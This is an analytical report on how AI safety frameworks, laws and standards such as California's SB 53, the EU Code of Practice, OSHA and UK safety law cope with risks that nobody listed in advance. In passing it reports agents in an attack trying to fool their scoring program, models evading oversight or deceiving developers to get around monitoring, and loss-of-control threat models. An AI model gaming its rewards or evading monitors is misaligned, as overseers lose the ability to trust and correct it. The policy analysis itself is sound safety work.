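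Setting out the steps helps researchers see where evidence would be most valuable, but it can give false comfort if harm doesn't require every step. In the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them, an example of flawed rewards. They took part in a real attack without any obvious need for a long-term goal. The harm was far from severe, but a company reassured by the low probability of long-term goals would have underestimated the danger.

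Outside reviewers can look for such missing routes. After examining Google DeepMind's safety case that a model could not scheme, Barrett and colleagues recommended that reviewers analyze the routes to harm themselves and compare their analysis with the developer's. The team's own analysis covered models used inside the company. Possible consequences included disrupted Google services, attacks on national infrastructure and disabled safety mechanisms on other AI systems. Barrett and colleagues point out that a credible route to harm that does not require the tested capabilities would weaken the theoretical basis of the safety case.

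Suppose the company has shown that a model is bad at evading oversight. That is reassuring about any route to harm that requires hiding from a monitor, but much less so if the model could do the damage in an unmonitored system or finish before anyone responds. More tests of evasion would not expose this gap, but a reviewer with a different list of routes might find it.

### The holistic assessments of Gemini 4 Argon

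In October 2026, Google supplemented its tests of Gemini 4 Argon against particular capability levels with two "holistic" assessments, one of ML R&D risks and one of loss of control. For ML R&D, Google started from a threat model and reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also reported that some components of the work were becoming automated, but that humans remained involved.

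The finding about components is useful because a company that looks at the parts of the work can notice automation earlier. The ML R&D acceleration level gives a late warning because it depends on the overall pace of progress. A month later, METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which doesn't contradict Google's finding because the two concern different companies.

For loss of control, Google states the scope and key assumptions of its assessment separately from the main findings. This makes the argument easier to criticise, since when an assessment misses a route to harm, the cause is often an assumption that its authors thought too obvious to defend.

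Broad assessments can surprise the people who carry them out, as METR's did at Anthropic. METR's team would probably have learned less from a test with a fixed pass mark, but the team already knew that it was investigating the speed of AI research.

Google's holistic assessments have the same limit. Both cover domains already in the company's framework, so investigators are most likely to find new routes to harm within those domains, such as a way of losing control that requires none of the capabilities described in the levels. An investigator studying how engineers use a model in AI research, for example, is unlikely to find a danger to railways.

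### Shared blind spots

Better threat models therefore reduce the foresight problem mainly in the domains that a company already studies. There they can expose missing steps, and sometimes a flaw in the whole approach. For instance, Shah and colleagues note that their plan for misuse assumes dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from a few large developers. If such a capability instead came from several easily reproduced components working together, tests of any single model could miss it, and an attacker could rebuild the safeguarded component without its safeguards.

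Shah and colleagues took their main misuse risks, including persuasion, from those that the AI safety community had already identified, notably in an international scientific report and in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind itself. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a risk that somebody else has found, but it means the companies' lists are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the lists are complete.

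Suppose there are 30 routes to severe harm and each of two teams finds 24 of them. If the teams' omissions are independent, the chance that both miss a given route is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so together they miss about one. If both teams have read the same papers and miss the same six, the second team finds nothing new. Their lists then match, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that nothing is missing.

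The kind of outside review that Barrett and colleagues recommend is therefore most valuable when the reviewers know different things from the company's staff. A railway engineer may spot a route that a second group of AI researchers would miss. Shah and colleagues similarly want the red teams that test safeguards to be separate from the people who build those safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots.

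Google DeepMind could also make its search for risks easier to check by publishing the risks it has considered and deferred, with the evidence that would make it reconsider them. The paper already does this for goal drift by naming the ability to monitor. A similar entry for each deferred risk would let outsiders see which warning signs the company is watching for and point out risks missing from the list.

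## Hazard lists and general safety duties in regulation

Governments had to deal with unlisted hazards in factories, power stations and aircraft long before frontier AI models existed. Their laws combine hazard lists with general duties. A hazard list names dangers in advance, or measures against them, such as a guard over every circular saw. A general duty requires an organisation to be reasonably safe whatever the hazard. Threshold frameworks are mostly hazard lists, so their designers can learn from how well general duties have dealt with the dangers that lists miss.

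### When each design is cheaper and fairer

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver went too fast. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to study the danger first, while standards usually take more work to follow and apply, because drivers have to predict how a court would rule and courts have to decide what was reasonable.

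Whether a specific rule or a general duty is cheaper depends largely on how often companies face the hazard. Suppose it costs $1 million to study a hazard and write a rule about it, and each company then spends $1,000 to look up the rule. Under a general duty, each company would instead spend $20,000 on advice about what the duty requires. The rule is cheaper once 53 companies face the hazard. If only twelve do, the rule costs $1,012,000 in total and the general duty costs $240,000. Frontier AI has few developers and its products change quickly, which on this reasoning favours a general duty.

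A rule is fairer in that people can find out beforehand what the law demands. Under a standard, a court may punish someone for breaking a requirement that nobody had spelled out. But a simple speed limit penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road, while allowing a reckless one to drive at 49 in fog. Kaplow treats this problem as a question of how detailed the law is, separate from when its content is decided. Legislators could add a lower limit for fog, but they would have to think of fog first, so more detail doesn't solve the foresight problem.

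### Britain's general duty

Britain used to protect workers mainly through lists of specific hazards. Mining law, for example, had detailed rules for work underground but almost nothing on the stability of waste tips. In 1966 a colliery waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Parliament added rules for tips in 1969.

Lord Robens, who chaired the National Coal Board at the time of the disaster, later led a government committee on workplace safety. The Robens Report of 1972 argued that Britain had too much safety law, including nearly 500 sets of regulations, yet millions of workers had no protection under it. The committee thought that having so many rules encouraged people to see safety as the government's job.

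The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put a general duty above the detailed regulations. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 requires similar protection for the public. An employer accused of breaking either duty must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

The Act has since covered a hazard that nobody could have listed in 1974, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which scientists identified only in 1977. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction under section 3 because its poorly maintained cooling towers could have spread the bacterium to passers-by. Parliament had not needed to amend the Act, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

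But by the time of the offence, the danger was well known. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords explained that the Act covers risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. The general duty therefore avoids the wait for a new law, but somebody still has to discover the hazard.

The Act partly addresses this in section 6, which requires people who design or make articles for use at work to carry out "any necessary research" to discover the risks. Section 22 also lets an inspector stop an activity that they believe involves a risk of serious injury, even if the risk isn't on a list and no one has broken a specific rule. This power matters for AI because a duty that courts enforce only after harm would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

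### "Recognized hazards" in American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 combines specific rules with a general safety duty. Employers must follow detailed standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Section 5(a)(1), known as the general duty clause, also requires them to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

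Under OSHA's regulations, an employer that meets a standard also counts as meeting the general duty, but only for the condition the standard covers. For example, guarding saws properly does not count as meeting the general duty for chemical storage. Google DeepMind's acceptance rule is more permissive, because a model below every listed capability level counts as acceptable to develop and release, whatever other dangers it may pose.

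OSHA has applied the clause to some very unusual hazards. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer, Dawn Brancheau. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause, and a federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. The court relied on evidence that SeaWorld already recognised the hazard, including the company's incident reports and safety precautions.

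The clause is much weaker against a danger that nobody in the industry recognises. In 2000, health officials in Missouri learned that eight former workers at a microwave popcorn plant had a rare and severe lung disease. Investigators traced it to vapour from butter flavouring, which people had been eating without apparent harm. An OSHA inspector visiting the plant a few years earlier would have struggled to prove that the popcorn industry recognised the hazard.

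A hazard can also stay off the list for years after people recognise it. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. During that time the general duty clause may be the only protection OSHA can enforce.

### Nuclear accidents beyond the design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis includes a list of accidents and natural events that the plant must withstand. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the operator, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. The one that struck in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. It flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

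The design basis did not include the larger tsunami, but TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible and had not raised the plant's defences. A longer list of hazards would have helped only if the company had acted on it.

In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to prepare for external events beyond their design basis, and in 2019 it made this a permanent rule. Operators must assume that an event has cut off the plant's AC power and its normal access to cooling water, and they must still be able to keep the fuel cool, for instance with portable pumps and generators. Because the rule specifies what the plant has lost, operators don't need to predict the cause.

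An AI company could similarly plan how to regain control of its computers from a group of agents without working out how the agents would escape. It would still have to foresee which kinds of control it might lose.

The NRC's rule is also limited by foresight, because operators need only protect the portable equipment against natural events as severe as those in the design basis. A larger flood could destroy the equipment meant for dealing with it. The NRC's staff had wanted to require operators to account for updated flood and earthquake estimates, but the commissioners voted three to two to drop the requirement.

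### Special conditions for new aircraft

American aviation law has a procedure for designs that its rules did not anticipate. If a novel or unusual feature makes the existing safety standards inadequate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for that aircraft. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The FAA must write them before it certifies the design, so the manufacturer can't release the aircraft until they are in place.

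In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions requiring the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 to be designed to prevent uncontrolled overheating. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release hot gas, less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 batteries failed on two aircraft within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown about 52,000 hours.

The FAA had foreseen overheating, but Boeing's safety assessment had not allowed for a short circuit in one cell spreading to its neighbours. After the FAA grounded the fleet, Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The enclosure helps contain a battery fire whatever starts it.

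Special conditions also depend on someone noticing that a feature is novel. MCAS, a flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A congressional investigation found that Boeing employees had discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function could mean more certification work. AI developers would have the same incentive to present a new capability as an existing one if it led to a longer review.

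### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts also enforce a general duty through negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts decide whether someone was careless, and in many cases which harms they must pay for, based on what harm a reasonable person would have foreseen.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and burned a wharf. The court held that the ship's charterer was not liable for the fire, because it accepted that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that Post Office workers had left unattended. The explosion that burned him was unforeseeable, but the court allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

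Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it, just as a forecaster's success depends on how broadly the capability is described. If a model helped to crash trains through a flaw nobody knew about, the developer could argue that the particular sequence of events was unforeseeable, and the victims could reply that a cyber attack on infrastructure was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and autonomous AI agents, expects developers to argue that the causal pathway was too novel or obscure to foresee, but rejects that defence because accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place.

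A broad description of the harm would cover most new ways of causing it within a known domain. It would help less with a kind of harm that nobody had considered, unless the court made the description so broad that almost any harm from AI was foreseeable.

Making liability depend on foresight can also discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company investigates an obscure danger and writes a memo about it, a victim may later use the memo to help prove that the harm was foreseeable. A competitor that never looked may have a better defence, although a court could decide that it should have looked. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers after-the-fact liability inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, especially since society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers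 investigate properly.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone struck by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite. American law makes the neighbour pay even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions, because it treats blasting as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

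Strict liability avoids a dispute over whether the developer should have predicted a particular failure, and gives the developer a reason to look for risks that a court might otherwise excuse it for missing. But foresight can still matter, because courts traditionally limit strict liability to the harms that make an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away into killing their kittens. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the blasting company was not strictly liable, because this was not the kind of harm that made blasting dangerous. A court that thought of AI as dangerous because of weapons and cyber attacks might similarly refuse to apply strict liability to an entirely different harm.

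Legislators can write a broader rule. In a model bill for US states, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. Victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". But if a developer releases a model's weights, it would be strictly liable for five years for catastrophic harm from others' versions and uses of the model only if that harm was "reasonably foreseeable".

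Strict liability also works badly for the largest disasters. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil accepts that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that no company or insurer could pay the damages for a million deaths. He proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases when a company's conduct also risked a disaster too large to compensate. This could make companies more careful before a disaster, but only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can recognise that the same conduct risked a much larger one.

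In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, Kahn (2026) reports growing support for strict liability for AI companies, but warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The first American laws on frontier AI are closer to hazard lists. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The Act's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by these conditions:

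- By building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, the developer creates a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing materially to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm arises from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things.

The model must do one of three things: give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

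The risk must meet all of these conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the large-scale harm and the three kinds of behaviour as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

Suppose a gang uses a model's advice to break into railway signals and crash several trains, killing 200 people. This would not be a catastrophic risk under the Act, however foreseeable it is, because people directed the attack and no one built a listed weapon. If an agent carried out the same attack on its own, the Act would cover it. The Act would probably not cover an agent that ran a power grid and caused a deadly blackout by an innocent mistake, since a mistake is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes.

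The clause on evading control depends least on foresight. Like Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, it covers a model that escapes control, whatever the model does next. But the risk must still be foreseeable, and the harm must come from a single incident, so a gradual loss of human control through thousands of separate decisions would not qualify.

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in a framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds. A developer may also manage dangers outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but the Act does not require it to.

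The rules on reporting incidents have a similar limit. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A near miss involving an unlisted danger might be the best warning the state could get, but developers usually wouldn't have to report it under these rules.

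The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". Legislators could still amend that definition, but they planned only for changes in which models and companies the law covers, not in the dangers.

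### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended Act as closely tracking California's law, with a few important differences. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Despite those differences, the New York and California laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer working in both states therefore gains consistency, but New York's law doesn't cover any hazards that California's misses.

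The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a general duty. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the bill defined critical harm by a short list of causes and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A disaster that came about in an obscure way could easily fail to meet that requirement.

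### The draft SAFE AI Act

In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators had drafted a general duty of care for AI companies, but that their draft would also override state AI laws.

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a discussion draft of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 2 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say it would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". This wording bases liability on the model's actions towards its victims, so it does not depend on a list of weapons or crimes.

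The provision would probably treat several harms differently from how the state laws do. The comparison below assumes that each harm kills more than 50 people and that the risk was foreseeable.

| Harm | California and amended New York definition | SAFE AI Act liability provision, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a model's advice to crash trains | Not covered | Probably not covered if the model did what its user intended |
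| An agent attacks railway signals on its own | Covered | Covered if nobody intended the attack |
| An agent running a power grid causes a blackout by mistake | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Scientists follow a model's research plan and accidentally release a dangerous organism | Probably not covered, because nobody made a weapon | Uncertain, because people carried out the plan |

The provision's scope depends on whose intentions "unintended" refers to. It might cover the gang's attack if the word refers to the developer's intentions, since the developer did not want its model to help crash trains, but most deliberate misuse falls outside it if the word refers to the user's. The provision would also be much weaker against unforeseen harm if developers could defend themselves by showing that it was unforeseeable.

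Besides liability, the bill would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use could catch some dangers earlier than Google DeepMind's approach, which focuses on external release. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the government would also have emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

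That authority resembles the British inspector's power to stop dangerous work. It could apply to a hazard that no legislator had listed, if officials recognised the danger in time. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, officials could stop a dangerous model but would lack most of the testing that could help them identify one.

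## Duties in AI codes and standards to look for unlisted risks

European law, unlike the American laws, requires AI companies to look for dangers that legislators have not listed. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta refused.

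### How a company draws up its list

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the risks a company identifies must always include CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company must also compile its own list of risks that could stem from the particular model, analyse them and decide which are systemic.

Appendix 1 of the Code suggests what to consider for this list. It names five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, concentration of power and the welfare of animals. It then gives an explicitly non-exhaustive set of possible sources of risk. These include the 14 capabilities mentioned earlier, 10 tendencies (such as colluding with other models) and 13 features of a model or its setting (such as the number of users and access to tools). Capability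 levels tend to miss several of these sources.

The company must also consider outside information, such as forecasts, expert panels and public consultations. It must consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Suppose that many hospitals and pharmacies use agents built on the same model to order medicines. Each agent orders sensibly on its own. Then a factory that makes insulin closes for repairs, and on the same morning every agent orders six months' supply for its patients. If wholesalers hold two months of national demand, agents that buy for only a third of patients will empty the warehouses, and the other two thirds will soon have no insulin.

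The medicine shortage is not one of the four specified risks, because nobody has attacked anything or manipulated anyone, and the hospitals can still switch off their agents. The company has a fair chance of thinking of it, since the appendix includes public health among the types of risk, and the number of business users and poor coordination between AI systems among the sources. But somebody at the company still has to work out from these items that a medicine shortage could happen. The Code sets no minimum effort for the search and no test of whether the resulting list of risks is complete.

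Even so, the Code's duty is stronger than Google DeepMind's promise to keep looking for further domains. Google DeepMind largely finishes identifying risks before a model exists. The Code requires a company to identify the risks of each model before putting it on the market, though the company can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

### What counts as a systemic risk

A risk on the company's first list remains only if it meets the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend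 on the models.

The definition therefore includes foreseeability. It doesn't strictly exclude unforeseeable effects, since a widely used model could meet this condition through its reach alone. But before release, a company can list only the risks it foresees.

The insulin shortage is more likely to fail the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The company could argue that much older models order medicines just as well. An official could reply that hospitals trust only the newest models to order them, but the company makes the first decision. The requirement keeps the Code focused on frontier models. It also excludes new harms from ordinary capabilities, such as the password guessing in Gemini's break-ins, unless they fall under one of the four specified risks.

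### Testing and accepting the risk

If the company does identify the shortage as a systemic risk, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the risk after release.

The tests must include open-ended testing, which under Measure 3.2 should aim at "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing is part of the analysis of each risk that the company has already identified, and its stated purpose is to understand that risk better. Testers analysing the insulin shortage might run hundreds of ordering agents together and discover that they hoard antibiotics too, but the Code doesn't require anyone to test ordering agents if the shortage isn't on the company's list.

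Testers could still find the shortage by accident. Someone studying loss of control might run many agents together and notice that they all respond to bad news in the same way. The company would then have to consider this when it next identified risks, because Measure 2.1 covers relevant information about the model. Such a discovery is more likely if the tests for listed risks closely resemble the conditions in which the unlisted risk would appear.

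The company next decides whether each risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the rules for the four specified risks are stricter.

| | The four specified risks | Risks the company identifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| When the company must assess the risk | Always | If it thinks of the risk and judges it systemic |
| Scenarios and open-ended testing | Required | Required |
| Criteria for accepting the risk | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached | The same kind of tiers, or other appropriate criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

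The more flexible rule makes sense for the insulin shortage. A capability tier would be a poor measure of the danger, because an agent that is better at ordering medicines isn't necessarily more likely to hoard them. The company could instead limit how much the agents' combined orders may rise in a simulated shortage. But the Code requires only capability tiers to be measurable, so the company could also choose a vague criterion that is hard to check.

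The company must also explain why its criteria, with a safety margin, make the overall systemic risk acceptable. It could use this explanation to allow for risks it hasn't identified, but the Code doesn't require it to. Google DeepMind's acceptance rule requires no such explanation.

Measure 4.2 then allows the company to continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. This is broader than Google DeepMind's rules, some of which don't apply to further development. But the Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes. Before the model goes on the market, lighter tests at points the company chooses can be enough. A model meant only for internal use, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, might therefore never get a full assessment. OpenAI says its process for meeting the Code applies to models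 it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight.

### Changes after release

The insulin shortage becomes dangerous only once many hospitals use the agents, which may happen long after the model's release. The Code has an advantage here over Google DeepMind's framework, which doesn't require a new assessment when the number of users grows. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report on a model and carry out a new full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in how people use the model and a near miss.

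The new assessment starts with identifying risks, so the company gets another chance to notice the shortage. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months anyway. But someone has to recognise that the hospitals' purchases matter, and a company that has never considered medicine supplies may see the growth in orders only as good business.

Outside researchers might be the first to notice an unlisted risk. The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow the rules. But it ties this access to particular identified risks, and a company can withhold access to a model that it considers no riskier than an earlier safe one. One condition for that exemption is that the company does not "reasonably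 foresee" a materially different scenario.

### Enforcement and company practice in 2026

The obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, require mitigations, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss a company's risk assessments with its staff, and may use the stronger powers if the dialogues are not enough.

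The AI Office can learn of new dangers from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, as well as from companies. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an alert from the panel about systemic risks can lead the office to evaluate a model directly. If a panel member realized that ordering agents could cause a medicine shortage, the office could investigate even if no company had listed the risk.

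It is less certain that officials will find such risks themselves. In a statement published with the chapter and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of watching developments at the frontier. They wanted the office to set up a foresight unit. They also wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

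Outsiders can't easily tell how seriously companies take the duty to compile their own lists. Each company must describe its identification process to the AI Office but needs to publish only summaries, and only when they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The existing public documents suggest that companies stay close to the specified risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code, says that the company has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks. But it currently addresses only the four risks that the Code specifies. The evaluations it describes test threats and scenarios that OpenAI has already identified through threat modelling, and the framework doesn't mention open-ended testing. It also defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm",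 with the same minimum figures for deaths and damage as California's law.

OpenAI may have searched widely and found no other systemic risk, or the full version sent to the AI Office may contain more. But the published list includes only the four compulsory risks, so the duty to search has not visibly added anything.

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers for every specified risk, including manipulation. OpenAI's exploratory approach to manipulation has no tiers, so it also seems to fall short of the Code. If the AI Office accepts this approach, even a specified risk can go without the criteria the Code requires.

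Anthropic has a similarly short list in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control.

### International standards

General standards for risk management describe the search for risks more broadly than the AI companies do. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a guide for organisations of any kind. Its 2018 edition says that an organisation should find, recognise and describe risks whether or not it controls their sources. It also says that the organisation should look for signs of emerging risks and consider the limits of its knowledge and the biases and assumptions of the people involved. Considering these limits, biases and assumptions matters for AI companies because their lists of risks draw on much the same research.

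ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the same process and adds guidance on each step and a catalogue of AI-specific sources of risk, such as a system's level of automation and the complexity of its environment. A company could use the catalogue to help it look for risks, as it could use the Code's Appendix 1. Neither ISO standard names particular catastrophes that a company must always assess, so a careless company could overlook even the well-known ones.

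The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses unlisted risks most directly. It says organisations should have the methods, staff and documentation to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks. They should also document the risks they can't measure, and have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once they find it. OpenAI, by contrast, excludes risks it can't measure from its tracked categories.

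All three texts are voluntary and leave the search method to the organisation. OpenAI says the NIST framework informs its approach, and the company has a plan for responding to a broad range of AI safety incidents. But such a plan helps only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

### How twelve company frameworks score

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has measured how far company frameworks fall short of such standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance each count for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, and 100% if it meets the highest possible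 standard. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", score lower than firm ones. At least two other researchers reviewed every score.

The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic did best with 34% and Cohere worst with 8%. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall and 22% on risk identification.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they had a procedure, carried out before release by the company or by outsiders, for discovering new domains of risk or new routes to harm. Amazon scored 10%, G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, and the other nine, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 0%.

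Google DeepMind's score of zero for unknown risks is somewhat harsh. Stelling and colleagues scored version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, which already included a promise to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains". They quoted this sentence as evidence about known risks but gave no credit for it under unknown risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares five companies' frameworks with the Code, counts the sentence as work on unknown risks. A score of 10%, which SaferAI's scale reserves for a practice that a framework barely acknowledges, would be easy to defend. Version 3.1 still describes no method for finding other risk domains, so it would probably not score much higher.

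Meta's score of zero doesn't reflect the more substantial process in its framework, which describes workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, and new tests if they find any. Stelling and colleagues credited this under a separate heading, monitoring for novel risks after release, where Meta scored 50% for its process and 75% for feeding new risks back into its assessments. No other company scored nearly as high. But they also note that Meta updates its assessments only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, which may be too late to catch weaker but still harmful capabilities.

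The search for unknown risks counts for a fifth of the risk identification score and only 5% of the overall score. A perfect procedure for finding unlisted risks would raise Google DeepMind's overall score from 20% to 25%, and a company could score up to 95% without searching for them at all. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well a company deals with the foresight problem.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall, but only 10% on unknown risks. Companies can improve their governance by copying one another, but none has a good written procedure for finding unknown risks that the others could copy. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer, with its search for unknown unknowns.

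These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored only the frameworks, leaving out research papers and reports on individual models. For example, Anthropic published work on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because it didn't commit in its framework to continuing that work. A company may search for unknown risks more thoroughly than its framework suggests. It may also do less than it promises, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

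## Open-ended testing for risks nobody listed

An ordinary test gives the model a task, such as breaking into a copy of a plant's network, and sets a pass mark. Open-ended testing for unknown risks has neither, so a written procedure for it has to give testers other ways to choose what to try and decide which results matter. Testers might have people from many professions use the model for their own work, or they might run it on thousands of varied prompts and read the strangest replies.

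Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon a score of 10% for finding unknown risks because the company said its internal red teamers surface "early insights into emerging critical capabilities". But Amazon did not commit to having them look for new risks.

### Red teaming without a list

SaferAI's own proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), calls for open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without keeping to risk categories chosen in advance. The purpose is to find new risks, unlike that of the open-ended testing in the EU's code. Company staff and outsiders would both do the testing, with enough time, expertise and access, and the company would promise not to suppress the outsiders' findings.

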